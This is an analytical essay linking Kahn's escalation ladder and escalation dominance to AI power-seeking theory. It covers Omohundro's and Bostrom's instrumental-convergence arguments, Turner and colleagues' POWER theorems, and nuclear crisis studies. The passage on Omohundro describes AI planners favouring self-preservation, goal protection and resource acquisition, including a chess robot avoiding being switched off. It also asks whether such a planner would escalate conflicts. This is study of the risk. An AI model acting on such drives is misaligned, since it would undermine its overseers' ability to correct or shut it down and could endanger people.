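# Escalation Dominance and Power-Seeking: Would an Option-Maximizing AI Planner Climb the Escalation Ladder?

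## The escalation ladder, freedom of action and goal-directed planners

Escalation dominance is an idea from Cold War nuclear strategy. The American strategist Herman Kahn introduced it in 1965 to describe a state with such a marked advantage over some range of levels of conflict that its rival expects to lose by escalating further. In artificial intelligence, several researchers have argued that, for a wide range of goals, a machine that plans well will tend to seek power by gathering resources and keeping its options open. The two ideas developed in separate literatures, but both assume that freedom of action is valuable. Together they raise the possibility that a planner seeking the widest freedom of action might escalate a conflict to get it.

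Language models already use some of the strategists' vocabulary. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models referred to the "escalation ladder" and its rungs while working out their moves, though their prompts mentioned "escalation control".

### Escalation and thresholds

Strategists use "escalation" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech, where it can mean any worsening of a conflict. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a RAND monograph written for the US Air Force by Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller and colleagues, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Daniel Post, who teaches at the US Naval War College, told the British magazine Prospect that extra air sorties in the war in Ukraine are "not really escalation", but that a Russian strike on NATO supply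 dumps outside Ukraine would take the war to a new level.

Because thresholds depend on how the participants perceive them, a side can cross one without meaning to. Morgan and his co-authors therefore separate deliberate escalation from inadvertent escalation, in which a side acts on purpose but misjudges how the enemy will read the act, and from accidental escalation, in which nobody intended the act. The Air Force asked for their study because escalation had run out of control in a 2004 war game sponsored by its director of strategic planning, surprising both players and controllers, and the same had happened in other major games of those years. An AI planner has the same problem, because it can weigh only the thresholds that its model of the world contains.

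Kahn, quoted in a Hudson Institute collection, argued that a side might escalate deliberately because it could usually win a limited conflict by increasing its effort, provided the other side did not offset the increase. He thought that fear of the rival's reaction, or overreaction, deterred escalation more than the cost of the step itself. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022), the temptation to escalate is strongest when a state's existence is at stake and when it is losing at the current level. Escalating looks less risky than backing down in the first case, and less risky than staying at the current level in the second.

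### Kahn's ladder

Kahn trained as a physicist and joined RAND in 1947. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he still wrote that escalation would probably run out of control. The superpowers managed the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 step by step, and three years later Kahn published *On Escalation*, which contains the ladder. The ladder has 44 rungs, from a crisis that neither side quite believes in to a war in which a state fires everything it has. Kahn sorted the rungs into seven groups separated by six thresholds. Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder* lists all the rungs and reproduces much of his text.

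| Group | Rungs | An example | Threshold on entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis manoeuvring | 1–3 | Solemn and formal declarations (3) | none |
| Traditional crises | 4–9 | Show of force (5) | Don't rock the boat |
| Intense crises | 10–20 | Large conventional war (12) | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | Local nuclear war, as an example to the enemy (21) | No nuclear use |
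| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | Demonstration attack on the enemy's homeland (26) | Central sanctuary |
| Military central wars | 32–38 | Slow-motion war against the enemy's weapons (34) | Central war |
| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | Spasm or insensate war (44) | City targeting |

Nuclear weapons first appear at rung 15, "Barely Nuclear War", which is lower than the table suggests. This rung covers a weapon that goes off by accident or without authority, or one that a side fires on purpose and passes off as a mistake. The historian Lawrence Freedman, speaking to Prospect, put first use there and counted almost thirty distinct ways of using nuclear weapons after it. But Kahn placed the nuclear threshold between rungs 20 and 21, because rung 21 is the first use that nobody could mistake for an accident.

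He thought this line stronger than any other available in wartime because it was clear, easy to define, and low on the scale of violence. But he also thought it fragile. He wrote that two or three uses would weaken it until it no longer prevented further use in an intense dispute, and that states can seldom restore a convention once they have broken it. So a state that crosses the line may permanently remove, for both sides, a point at which the fighting could have stopped.

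The order of the rungs is less obvious than the image of a ladder implies. A "peaceful" worldwide embargo or blockade (rung 20) stands above a limited attack on the enemy's forces (rung 19) because the embargo continues after the attack has ended. At rung 13, "Large Compound Escalation", a state retaliates in a different part of the world from the main conflict, so the overall level of escalation can rise even if each act stays fairly low on the ladder. Georgetown Security Studies Review describes the rungs as increasingly risky, provocative and violent, but these are different scales and may rank the same two acts differently.

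Kahn knew most of this. He called the ladder a "methodological device" and a "scenario generator", said that none of its many paths from a low-level crisis to all-out war was inevitable, and devoted a chapter to "Defects of the Escalation-Ladder Metaphor". He also compared escalation to a lift in a department store with seven floors, each with its own range of options. That image suits the thresholds better, since many choices are made within a floor. His hypothetical Soviet ladder differed from the American one, which is a serious problem if each side uses its own ladder to interpret the other's moves.

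His critics went further. Freedman finds the ladder "too neat", and dangerously misleading without Kahn's explanations. Kevin Tebbit, a former head of Britain's Ministry of Defence, recalled that he and his colleagues mocked it as "99 steps to Armageddon", partly because Britain and France never had the forces to stop at most of the steps. I think Rand Rosenblatt made the deepest objection. In *On War and Violence, Real and Abstract*, which he wrote for the Harvard Crimson when the book came out, he complained that Kahn had left out who is fighting whom, where and why. The abstraction might fit a superpower confrontation over Berlin or Cuba, but in Vietnam, Rosenblatt wrote, careful steps up the ladder appeared to be having the opposite of their intended effect.

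A model can still use the ladder's 44 rungs as a list of positions in a conflict, but not as a law about which position comes next or as proof that both sides see the same list. Antulio Echevarria's *Herman Kahn and Escalation* (2021) describes Kahn's escalation as a bargaining process with steps along its path, and people can break off a bargain or retreat from an earlier position. Going down the ladder is harder than going up, though, since Kahn observed that an agreement usually takes two sides while one aggressive side is enough to start a quarrel.

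### Freedom of action

Kahn's ladder describes where two sides stand. Other military theorists focus on what a side can still do from its position, and they treat this freedom of action as the thing worth fighting over.

The clearest statement comes from *Introduction to Strategy*, published in French in 1963 by André Beaufre, a French general who served on the headquarters staff during the defeat of 1940 and commanded the French forces at Suez in 1956. Shurkin (2020) translates the central passage in *Grand Strategy Is Total*. Beaufre defines strategy as a dialectic of two wills that use force to settle their conflict. Each side picks a decisive point at which to strike the other and needs a preparatory manoeuvre to reach it. Whoever blocks the enemy's manoeuvre and completes his own wins. The contest is therefore a "struggle for liberty of action", in which each side tries to keep its own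 and deny the other's. To do so, a commander must divide his resources sensibly between guarding against the enemy's manoeuvre, carrying out his own, and landing the decisive blow.

Beaufre credited this principle to Marshal Ferdinand Foch, and Shurkin thinks Beaufre stayed close to Foch on the essentials. Beaufre added the nuclear setting. An Inter-American Defense College article on Beaufre therefore overstates a little when it calls the principle a unique aspect of his thought.

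Beaufre's example of lost freedom of action is France in the 1930s. The French army was large and well equipped, but it was built only for total war after full mobilisation. When Hitler moved into the Rhineland and later against Czechoslovakia, French leaders had to choose between total war and doing nothing. A small, fast-moving force would have given them an option in between. Beaufre favoured tactical nuclear weapons for a similar reason. They added what Kahn would call a rung below all-out nuclear war, where France could show that it was serious and the enemy could still stop.

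Beaufre, however, thought the danger of escalation narrowed nuclear powers' freedom of action, so this freedom does not simply grow as a state climbs the ladder. Because direct war was close to suicide, a state had to work in the "narrow margin" that remained, through diplomacy, economic pressure, proxies, and small seizures that stayed below the other side's threshold. Someone following Beaufre would often seek freedom of action low on the ladder and try to tie the enemy down there, as the Lilliputians tied Gulliver.

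John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and Air Force colonel, reached a similar principle. He set out most of his ideas in briefings, which Air University Press has published as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*. Near the start of the longest, "Patterns of Conflict", a slide headed "Human Nature" gives the goal as to survive, to survive on one's own terms, or to improve one's "capacity for independent action". Boyd adds that competition for limited resources may force a person or group to diminish an adversary's capacity for independent action, deny him survival on his own terms, or make his survival impossible.

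The word "may" matters in that passage because Boyd's argument depends on scarcity. When two parties need the same resources, one party's freedom of action reduces the other's. When they don't, his argument doesn't support the step from wanting freedom of action to attacking someone else's. In his introduction to the published briefings, Grant Hammond summarises Boyd as holding that survival and prosperity depend on maximising freedom of action or "making common cause" with others who have the same goals. Members of an alliance give up some independence but can often do more as a result.

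### Planners, rewards and instrumental goals

AI researchers have a formal way to describe choices of this kind. They use "planner" to mean a program that compares courses of action by their expected consequences and picks the one that scores best. A planner needs a model of the world and a way of scoring outcomes, but it doesn't need feelings or ambitions.

The usual model is a Markov decision process. It contains a set of states in which the world can be, the actions open to the planner in each, and, for every state and action, the probabilities of the states that may follow. A reward function attaches a number to each state, and those numbers are the planner's goal in formal dress. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. To score a policy, one adds up the rewards it can expect over time, with later rewards counting for less:

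value = expected sum of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Here R(s₀) is the reward in the present state, R(s₁) is the reward one step later, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A policy is optimal if no other policy beats it on this score. Changing the discount factor can change which policy is optimal. Suppose a planner can have one unit of reward at the next step or three units three steps from now. With γ at 0.9, the near reward is worth 0.9 and the far one about 2.19, so the planner waits. With γ at 0.5, they are worth 0.5 and about 0.38, so it takes the near reward.

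"Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. If Kahn was right that two or three nuclear uses wear the threshold away, a faithful model's state has to include how often someone has crossed it before, as well as the current rung. In the basic version, only one party chooses, and the rival's actions enter through the probabilities as chance events. This leaves out Beaufre's dialectic of two wills.

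The claim that such planners share certain tendencies predates any theorem about it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would improve themselves, protect their goals from change, protect themselves from damage, and acquire resources, unless their designers took care to counteract these tendencies. His example was a robot built only to play chess. Plans that keep the robot running score higher because it can't win games while switched off, and plans that obtain more computing power score higher because they improve its play. The robot would therefore favor both kinds of plan even if nobody had given it a wish to survive or to own things.

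Nick Bostrom gave the argument its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He distinguished final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help achieve something else. He argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so intelligence alone would not make a machine's aims humane. He also argued that agents with very different final goals would still share many instrumental ones, a claim he called instrumental convergence. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, better thinking, better technology, and resources as examples.

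Neither list includes freedom of action, but people understandably read it into both. Survival, money and technology all help because they keep more options open. Boyd's slide has a similar structure, putting the capacity to act ahead of any particular use of it.

These informal arguments have gaps. They apply to a wide range of goals, but not to all of them. For example, a planner whose goal is to be switched off by Friday has little reason to preserve itself after Friday. The arguments also largely leave out what a planner could lose by pursuing resources. Resources help with most goals, but fighting for them may not be the best plan when the fight could destroy the planner or the thing it values. Alexander Turner and co-authors later proved theorems about when optimal policies keep options open, though how widely the theorems apply depends on their assumptions.

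The phrase "option-maximising planner" is also ambiguous. It can mean a planner that keeps options open while they serve its goal and gives them up once the goal is within reach. It can also mean a planner whose designer has made the number of open options the reward itself, so that it has no further goal to trade them for. The arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom concern the first kind, and a claim about one kind does not automatically hold for the other.

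### Having the means, making the threat, making the move

The two vocabularies let us turn the possibility raised at the start into a more exact question. If we treat the levels of a conflict as states, and a planner prefers states that leave more options open, will it escalate?

"Seeking power at a higher rung" can describe having the means to win at that rung, threatening to go there, or going there. Kahn's escalation dominance, a capacity to enjoy "marked advantages in a given region of the escalation ladder", is about having the means. He thought that even a state able to strike first with nuclear weapons would be less likely to use that ability, or explicitly threaten to use it, than to gain some extra pressure from it in a crisis. Having the means gives a state another course of action without, for the moment, using any up.

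A threat works differently from a nuclear strike because its effect depends on what the rival believes. The two are also very different for a planner choosing among states, because only the strike crosses the nuclear threshold. Kahn blurred the distinction when he wrote that threats to use nuclear weapons "are a kind of use", though he had a point politically.

Several rungs of the ladder are themselves threats. A state that issues a nuclear ultimatum is threatening to go to rung 21 or above, and is already on rung 16. Tebbit explains that British planners in the Cold War meant to use a single theatre nuclear weapon chiefly to signal that a strategic attack could follow. Using it would have crossed the nuclear threshold and also threatened to cross the next one. The distinction between means, threat and move therefore has to be made for a specific rung, for example between the means to win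 at rung 21, a threat to go to rung 21 and the move to rung 21.

Acquiring the means to win at a higher rung, threatening to move there, and moving there have different drawbacks. The means cost money and may alarm a rival into building its own. A threat risks the threatener's reputation and sometimes its ability to back down. Moving up can close off the lower rungs for both sides. So even if a planner would acquire the means, it doesn't follow that it would threaten to move up, and still less that it would move up.

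## What escalation dominance requires and whether it has worked

Escalation dominance is the capacity to hold marked advantages in a given region of the escalation ladder. In *On Escalation*, Kahn wrote that it depends on how the two sides' capabilities compare at the rung they occupy, what each side thinks would happen if the conflict moved to other rungs, and the means each has to move it there.

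RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* defines escalation dominance as a combatant's ability to hurt its adversary by escalating when the adversary cannot escalate effectively in return. The adversary may have no further step to take, or none that would leave it better off. Morgan and his co-authors treat this as a more realistic aim than the ideal, in which a side could win at any level and also choose which level decides the conflict.

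The two definitions can give different answers about the same conflict. Kahn's applies to a region of the ladder, so one side can dominate conventional war while its rival dominates limited nuclear war. In that case, the side that is stronger in conventional war doesn't have dominance by RAND's definition, because its rival can gain the advantage by escalating to limited nuclear war. Conversely, a side that is losing at the present rung doesn't have dominance there by Kahn's definition, but it meets RAND's if it could escalate effectively and its rival couldn't answer.

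Other writers have changed the term's meaning further. US Air Force doctrine of 2003, which the RAND monograph quotes, defined dominance as the ability to raise the enemy's costs of defiance while denying it the chance to neutralise those costs or escalate in return. Fitzsimmons (2017), in *The False Allure of Escalation Dominance*, requires that the rival always see further escalation as a losing bet, which makes the rival's beliefs part of the definition. *Why escalation dominance is not formal game theory but is still useful*, an article from the Bahraini research centre Derasat, defines the dominant side as one that at each rung can impose greater costs, tolerate retaliation better, or credibly threaten a further step that the opponent can't match without disproportionate harm. A side could therefore qualify through its tolerance for retaliation alone. The article attributes this looseness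 to the idea's origins in a field that didn't require mathematical precision.

### Four conditions

Behind these definitions are four conditions, and a side can meet some of them without meeting the rest.

A side needs an advantage at the rung it occupies. If it is winning there, it can stay put and leave its rival to decide whether to escalate. The advantage need not come from weapons. According to the RAND monograph, American reluctance to kill large numbers of civilians often gives insurgents an escalatory advantage. A weak enemy with a great deal at stake can also turn to irregular warfare or use its own citizens as human shields.

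Each side also has to estimate what would happen at other rungs, including how its rival would respond. Kahn (1970) argued in *The Concept of Escalation* that fear of this response deters escalation more than the drawbacks of the step itself. The two sides' estimates may differ, and neither side can fully check its own without fighting.

An advantage at another rung is useful only if a side can shift the conflict there and the rival cares what happens when it does. In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration raised the idea of responding to a Soviet-led attack on Western Europe by attacking the Soviets or their allies where American conventional forces were clearly superior, such as Cuba or the Far East. The United States had the means to do this, but according to the RAND monograph, the idea failed because Moscow might not have minded losing its outlying interests very much if it was defeating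 NATO in Europe.

Finally, the rival has to recognise that the other side is dominant. Morgan and his co-authors argue that the dominant side's threats are powerful only to the extent that the rival recognises this. This condition is hard to meet, because opponents misread even simple moves. In 1995, during NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, allied planners used cruise missiles for the first time in the conflict, against an air-defence target. They chose the missiles purely for operational convenience, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw their use as a major escalation.

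### Superior at the top, inferior in the middle

An invented example shows how one condition can hold while another fails. Red has invaded a province of Blue's ally. The numbers below measure how good or bad each possible ending is for each side, with a Red withdrawal set at zero for both.

| How the war ends | Value to Blue | Value to Red |
|---|---|---|
| Red withdraws | 0 | 0 |
| Conventional war, and Red keeps the province | −8 | +6 |
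| Limited nuclear war, and Red still keeps the province | −30 | +2 |
| All-out nuclear war | −100 | −1,000 |

Blue is far superior at the top of the escalation ladder, since an all-out war would hurt Red ten times as much as Blue. But Blue gains nothing by escalating. In a limited nuclear war, Red would still win the province and prefer fighting on to withdrawing, so Blue would lose 30 instead of 8. In an all-out war, Blue would lose 100. Blue therefore fights at the conventional level and loses, and Red, which can foresee this, has no reason to leave.

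By Kahn's definition, Blue dominates only the top of this ladder. By a literal reading of RAND's definition, Blue comes close to dominating the whole conflict, because it can escalate in a way that ruins Red, and Red has no higher level to move to. But that definition leaves out the harm that escalation does to the side that escalates. Counting Blue's options would also be a misleading way to judge its position, because neither of the two higher levels open to it is worth choosing.

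Suppose instead that Blue would lose only 5 in an all-out war, perhaps because Red has very few weapons that can reach Blue. All-out war is now better for Blue than losing the province, and Red will withdraw if it understands this. But if Red still mistakenly believes that Blue would lose 100, it will stay, Blue will attack, and Red will lose 1,000.

Blue may also be able to use its strength at the top without choosing all-out war. Go back to the original numbers, and suppose that Blue can take a step that creates some chance, *p*, of all-out war, and that whichever side will accept the greater chance gets its way. Blue's expected loss from the step is 100*p*, which is better than losing the province as long as *p* is below 8 percent. Red can have 0 by withdrawing. If it stays, it expects

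−1,000*p* + 6(1 − *p*),

which is above zero only while *p* is below about 0.6 percent. So Blue prevails in what Thomas Schelling called a "competition in risk taking", and it prevails because of its advantage at the top.

That result depends on how much Red has at stake. If withdrawing would bring down Red's government, so that Red loses 500 by withdrawing instead of nothing, Red will stay until *p* reaches about 50 percent. Blue now loses the contest, even though the weapons on both sides are the same as before.

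### Dominance in American policy

For much of the Cold War, Western strategists feared being in Blue's position. According to the RAND monograph, they worried that the Soviet Union might be able to fight a European war at a level of violence that suited it, and that NATO would have to choose between losing and escalating. If NATO could escalate only through massive retaliation, Moscow might not believe the threat.

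From the 1960s, as Soviet nuclear forces approached parity with American ones, officials looked for better responses on the middle rungs of the ladder. They developed limited nuclear options, which were weapons and plans meant to end a war short of general destruction, possibly by using nuclear weapons first. Fitzsimmons notes that NATO relied heavily on the possibility of such limited use to deter an attack. These options didn't require dominance, since NATO could want a usable reply at some rung without expecting to win at all of them.

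Colin Gray and Keith Payne went further in "Victory Is Possible" (1980), arguing that an adequate American posture would deny the Soviet Union any plausible hope of success at any level of strategic conflict. They also wanted the United States to be able to survive and recover from a nuclear war by combining attacks on Soviet forces with civil and missile defences. In the example, they hoped to turn Blue's −100 into a much smaller loss, so that its threat to go to the top would be believable. Many of their contemporaries thought that pursuing this ambition while the two arsenals were roughly equal was more dangerous than stabilising.

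Fitzsimmons says that the United States never explicitly codified escalation dominance in its declaratory policy, the policy it announces publicly. The term did appear in lower-level official documents. The Air Force's 2003 definition comes from a doctrine document on strategic attack, and RAND says in its preface that Air Force doctrine emphasised rapid attack as a way to achieve shock, paralysis and escalation dominance. Rivals presumably read doctrine as well as declaratory policy, so they would probably have seen this.

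After the Soviet collapse, American planners had something like dominance without having to argue for it. Elbridge Colby wrote that they became "accustomed to escalation dominance". Fitzsimmons, who quotes him, thinks this was due as much to events as to deliberate strategy.

NATO's 1999 air campaign against Serbia over Kosovo is probably the best case of escalation dominance working. In their RAND monograph, Morgan and his co-authors write that the alliance gradually came close to dominance and that Belgrade eventually recognised this, but they doubt that the label explains the outcome. Serbian leaders had hoped that their air defences, NATO's bombing errors or help from abroad would weaken the alliance. They saw each of these hopes fail while NATO became more determined to finish. An analyst would have to know all of this before calling NATO dominant, so the word adds little. For this reason,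 and because true dominance is rarely attainable against a challenging opponent, Morgan and his co-authors recommend treating it as a "philosophical aspiration" rather than a feasible policy objective.

### Fitzsimmons's objections and his alternative

Michael Fitzsimmons, then at the US Army War College, wrote his essay while the first Trump administration was preparing a review of American nuclear policy. He worried that China or Russia might try to seize a neighbour's territory before the United States could react, then begin losing to American conventional forces. Such a state would have more at stake than the United States and might see limited nuclear use as its last way to win. Fitzsimmons understood why that prospect would draw officials to escalation dominance, but he raised five objections to it.

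The challenger may care more about the outcome than its opponent does. In a war over Taiwan, Chinese leaders might believe that their regime's survival was at risk, while Americans would be fighting for order, stability and the credibility of their promises. Fitzsimmons asks whether the United States would risk losing Virginia Beach to defend Vilnius. A supporter of escalation dominance can reply that strength affects how much risk a side will accept, as Blue's advantage at the top of the ladder did in the example. This is a good reply when the two sides have similar stakes, but it fails when one side has much more at stake, as Red did once withdrawal would have brought down its government.

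Fitzsimmons's next objection concerns the conventional balance. Escalation dominance requires both sides to recognize one side's superiority below the nuclear threshold as well as above it, and he thought the American lead over China and Russia had become too narrow for anyone to predict the winner with confidence. He was judging the forces of 2017, and new weapons and more money might restore the lead. He also conceded that the United States could probably still foil or reverse such an attack, and that its conventional superiority in Korea was intact. Still, a rival that is visibly catching up has little reason to accept that it is permanently inferior.

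Even a side with a clear lead has to make decisions in a crisis, when leaders are under stress, short of time, and working from incomplete or conflicting intelligence. Fitzsimmons accepts that this hampers every strategy, but he thinks it is worse for dominance because the stronger side may underestimate its adversary's resolve, while the weaker side may gamble on a brief chance to escalate successfully. A side that would win at every rung can misjudge a threshold and still win, but it may still end up in a larger war than it wanted.

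New weapons also make it hard to say what the rungs are. Fitzsimmons asks where a Chinese attack that reversibly disables American military satellites belongs on the ladder, and whether a Russian cyberattack on the American power grid is more or less escalatory than a missile strike on European bases. The RAND monograph asks similar questions about poison gas and the bombing of cities, but remarks that the answers are often unimportant. This partly answers Fitzsimmons, because a side can often judge whether it is dominant without ranking every move on one scale. It has to know how its rival would respond to each move and who would then be better off. But each new type of weapon also gives the weaker side another possible advantage, and a single good option is enough to break the stronger side's dominance.

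The last objection is that seeking dominance in peacetime is provocative. Fitzsimmons fears that announcing it would cause unnecessary arms races, strengthen the factions in Moscow and Beijing most hostile to the United States, and divide NATO. He admits that announcements have limited effects and that rivals have plenty of motives of their own. Building the forces while keeping quiet about the aim doesn't easily avoid this problem, because superiority won't deter a rival that hasn't recognised it, and silence will do little to reassure a rival that can see it from the forces themselves.

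Of the five, the objection about stakes seems the strongest, because a state can buy weapons more easily than it can make itself care about a distant province. Fitzsimmons also warns Russia and China against seeking escalation dominance, and this is the only one of the five objections that he does not apply to them.

His alternative keeps much of the hardware. He wants nuclear forces with varied platforms, yields and operational characteristics, along with precision weapons, cyber and counter-space tools, and defences against other countries' weapons of the same kinds. He also wants better planning, exercises and command arrangements for limited war against nuclear-armed opponents, tailored to each one. The United States would aim to keep a limited war under control and would stop trying to convince all its rivals that they will always be inferior.

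Fitzsimmons concedes that the distinction between having advantages and having dominance is a fine one. It may be even finer to a Chinese planner, who can't tell from looking at the missiles which purpose they serve. But the two policies would lead a government to buy different amounts. If it wants a usable reply at several rungs, it can stop buying once it has those replies, whereas if it wants dominance, it has to keep buying until its rival has no good reply at any rung, and start again whenever the rival finds one.

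### Nuclear superiority in past crises

Nobody has tested escalation dominance directly, because it depends partly on what each side believed about wars that never happened. Political scientists have tested the narrower claim that nuclear strength helps a state get its way. Two of the best-known studies, both published in the January 2013 issue of the journal *International Organization*, seem to contradict each other.

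In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) examined fifty-two nuclear crisis dyads, or pairings of one nuclear-armed state with another during a crisis, to test whether the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. His theory, illustrated earlier by the example of Blue and Red, is that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a greater risk of one, so superiority works by changing the balance of resolve. Earlier scholars had mostly treated superiority and resolve as competing explanations.

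He used a probit regression, which estimates how several factors together change the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. States with nuclear superiority were more likely to win, even after he allowed for conventional strength and for the possibility that states don't get into crises at random. He also found some support for the idea that political stakes matter. A later chapter based on the same number of dyads, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, reports that superior states were over ten times more likely than inferior ones to achieve their basic goals.

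That is a very large effect to draw from fifty-two cases, several of which come from the same crises. Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the finding does not hold under reasonable changes to how the variables are coded or the model is built. They also thought the original analysis had substantially understated its uncertainty. In their reanalysis, the evidence pointed to a link between success and an assured second strike, the ability to hit back after absorbing a nuclear attack, rather than between success and superiority. If they are right, a state gains something from being able to retaliate but little from having more warheads than its opponent.

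Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied compellence, which means using threats to make another state change what it is doing or give something up, rather than to deter it from acting. They reasoned that a compellent threat is more likely to work if the challenger could seize the disputed thing by force, or if it could carry out the threat with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition well, because a state can't easily conquer a province by destroying it, and using a nuclear weapon would do the user great harm.

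Two scholars assembled a set of military threats made from 1918 to 2001. Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of their subsequent book, puts the number at 210 and explains that in each case a challenger demanded that a target change the status quo. Threats from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states, even after the scholars tried to correct for selection.

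| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises | More than 200 compellent threats, 1918–2001 |
| Comparison | Larger arsenal against smaller | Challengers with nuclear weapons against challengers without |
| What counts as success | The state achieves its basic goals | The target gives in to the demand |
| Finding | Superior states win more often | Nuclear-armed challengers do no better |

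Much of the disagreement arises because the two studies measure different things. Sechser and Fuhrmann mainly compare challengers that have nuclear weapons with challengers that don't, and many of their cases predate nuclear weapons. Kroenig looks only at crises between nuclear powers and compares the sizes of their arsenals. A state's arsenal could be no help in making demands of a non-nuclear neighbour, while having a larger arsenal could still help it in a confrontation with another nuclear power.

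Kroenig also counts success differently from Sechser and Fuhrmann. He counts a state as a winner if it achieves its basic goals, which some states can do just by keeping what they have, so some of his winners may have succeeded at deterrence. Sechser and Fuhrmann look for targets that gave something up, and they accept that nuclear weapons may work as a deterrent. Some cases fall in between. The Arms Control Association's review describes how a state might seize territory and rely on the fear of nuclear war to keep the victim from resisting, as Russia did in Ukraine. That state has used its nuclear weapons to help change the status quo, but it may never have made a demand that could be counted. Sechser and Fuhrmann discuss this possibility in their book.

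The three scholars debated this online in 2013 without settling it. Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that the debate has gone wrong because neither side deals adequately with strategic selection. In a slowly developing crisis, a state that expects to lose can back out early. The states that remain are well matched in commitment and capability, so an observer can't predict the winner from their arsenals, and the outcome depends on the signals they send during the crisis. A surprise threat is different because the target has had no chance to back out.

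Their argument implies that it is hard to learn about dominance from crises. Where one side was plainly dominant and both knew it, the weaker side would often have given way before a crisis began, so the clearest successes of dominance would be missing from the data. Researchers can use statistical corrections for selection, but these depend on assumptions about disputes that nobody observed. Defenders of dominance can't simply count every absent crisis as a success, since a state may stay out of a crisis because it never wanted anything from the other side.

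*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) offers another reason for the conflicting results. Nuclear crises do not all follow the same logic, so a study's findings depend on which cases it includes and how it codes them. The article sorts crises by whether a state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first and by how far leaders can control escalation. Superiority should matter more in some types than in others, so one average across all of them could mislead. A commentator at the Stimson Center similarly thinks that conclusions about the nuclear balance depend on just a few key cases in which leaders took obvious risks, and that the Congo and Angola are not among them.

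None of these studies measures all of escalation dominance. Kroenig's variable compares the size of two arsenals, which mainly reflects strength at the top of the ladder, and he controls for conventional forces to isolate the nuclear effect. Dominance requires both nuclear and conventional strength, and the weaker side must recognise its weakness. Even if his estimate is correct, it supports the claim that strength at the top can help a state in a crisis but leaves open whether superiority across many rungs would help more.

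### India and Pakistan in May 2025

Analysts were applying the idea of escalation dominance to India and Pakistan before Fitzsimmons wrote in 2017, and the two countries' four-day conflict in 2025 revived the argument. On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India fired missiles at what it called militant sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Pakistan said it shot down several Indian aircraft in response, and India's most senior military officer later acknowledged some losses. After days of drone attacks and shelling, India struck Pakistani air bases on 10 May, Pakistan attacked Indian bases, and a ceasefire followed the same day.

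Many Indian commentators saw this as escalation dominance. In their account, India went on to hit more valuable targets, including an air base beside Pakistan's military headquarters in Rawalpindi. Pakistan could not match the strikes and asked for a halt. The Indian government says that a Pakistani general telephoned his Indian counterpart to propose one. Pakistani officials instead stress the aircraft Pakistan shot down and its own strikes on 10 May. They say that Pakistan restored deterrence, and they credit American mediation for the ceasefire, though India denies that anyone mediated.

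The Indian claim is strongest on the first condition, an advantage at the rung the two sides had reached by 10 May. It is much weaker on recognition, since Pakistan's leaders publicly describe the outcome as a success and may plan for the next crisis on that basis. The fighting also stopped before either side could learn what would have happened one rung higher. India's position was roughly the reverse of Blue's, with an arguable lead in the middle of the ladder and none at the top, where the two nuclear arsenals are similar in size. India might have dominated one region of the ladder under Kahn's definition. RAND's definition would also require that Pakistan had no escalation left that could improve its situation, and Pakistan has long kept short-range nuclear weapons to give itself such an option.

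## What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) formalized the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They asked what optimal policies in Markov decision processes usually look like when the environment is known but the goal is not. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. The critics discussed below accept the proofs but dispute what they imply about real AI systems, and much of that dispute is about the word "most".

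### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money is power in this sense, while a person under physical restraint has very little of it. To measure how much power a planner has in a given state, they imagine handing it one goal after another, work out how well it could do at each goal from that state, and take the average:

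POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state and γ is the discount factor. R is a reward function drawn from some probability distribution, and E is the average over that distribution. V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that the best policy for R would earn from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s) because the planner gets that reward just for being in s. The weights on later rewards are γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. Without that fraction, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

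Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A planner stuck in one end state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of such a number. If it can choose between two end states and stay in the better one, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With three end states its POWER is 3/4, and with four it is 4/5, so each extra option adds less than the one before.

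As the discount factor γ rises, a planner's POWER depends less on temporary options and more on where it can remain. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, a planner can stay in a lower state indefinitely, but if it moves to an upper state, it has to come back at the next step. When γ is close to 0, its POWER in the lower state is close to 2/3, because only the next step matters much, and it can choose either state for that step. As γ approaches 1, its POWER falls to about 0.58, because it can spend at most half its time in the upper state.

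POWER also depends on which goals go into the average. If the distribution contains only a reward function that rewards being switched off, the switched-off state has the highest POWER. To say that one state generally gives more power than another, Turner and colleagues therefore needed a comparison that doesn't favour any state from the start.

### What "most reward functions" means

Their solution was to keep the rewards the same but change which states receive them. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that can be made from it this way.

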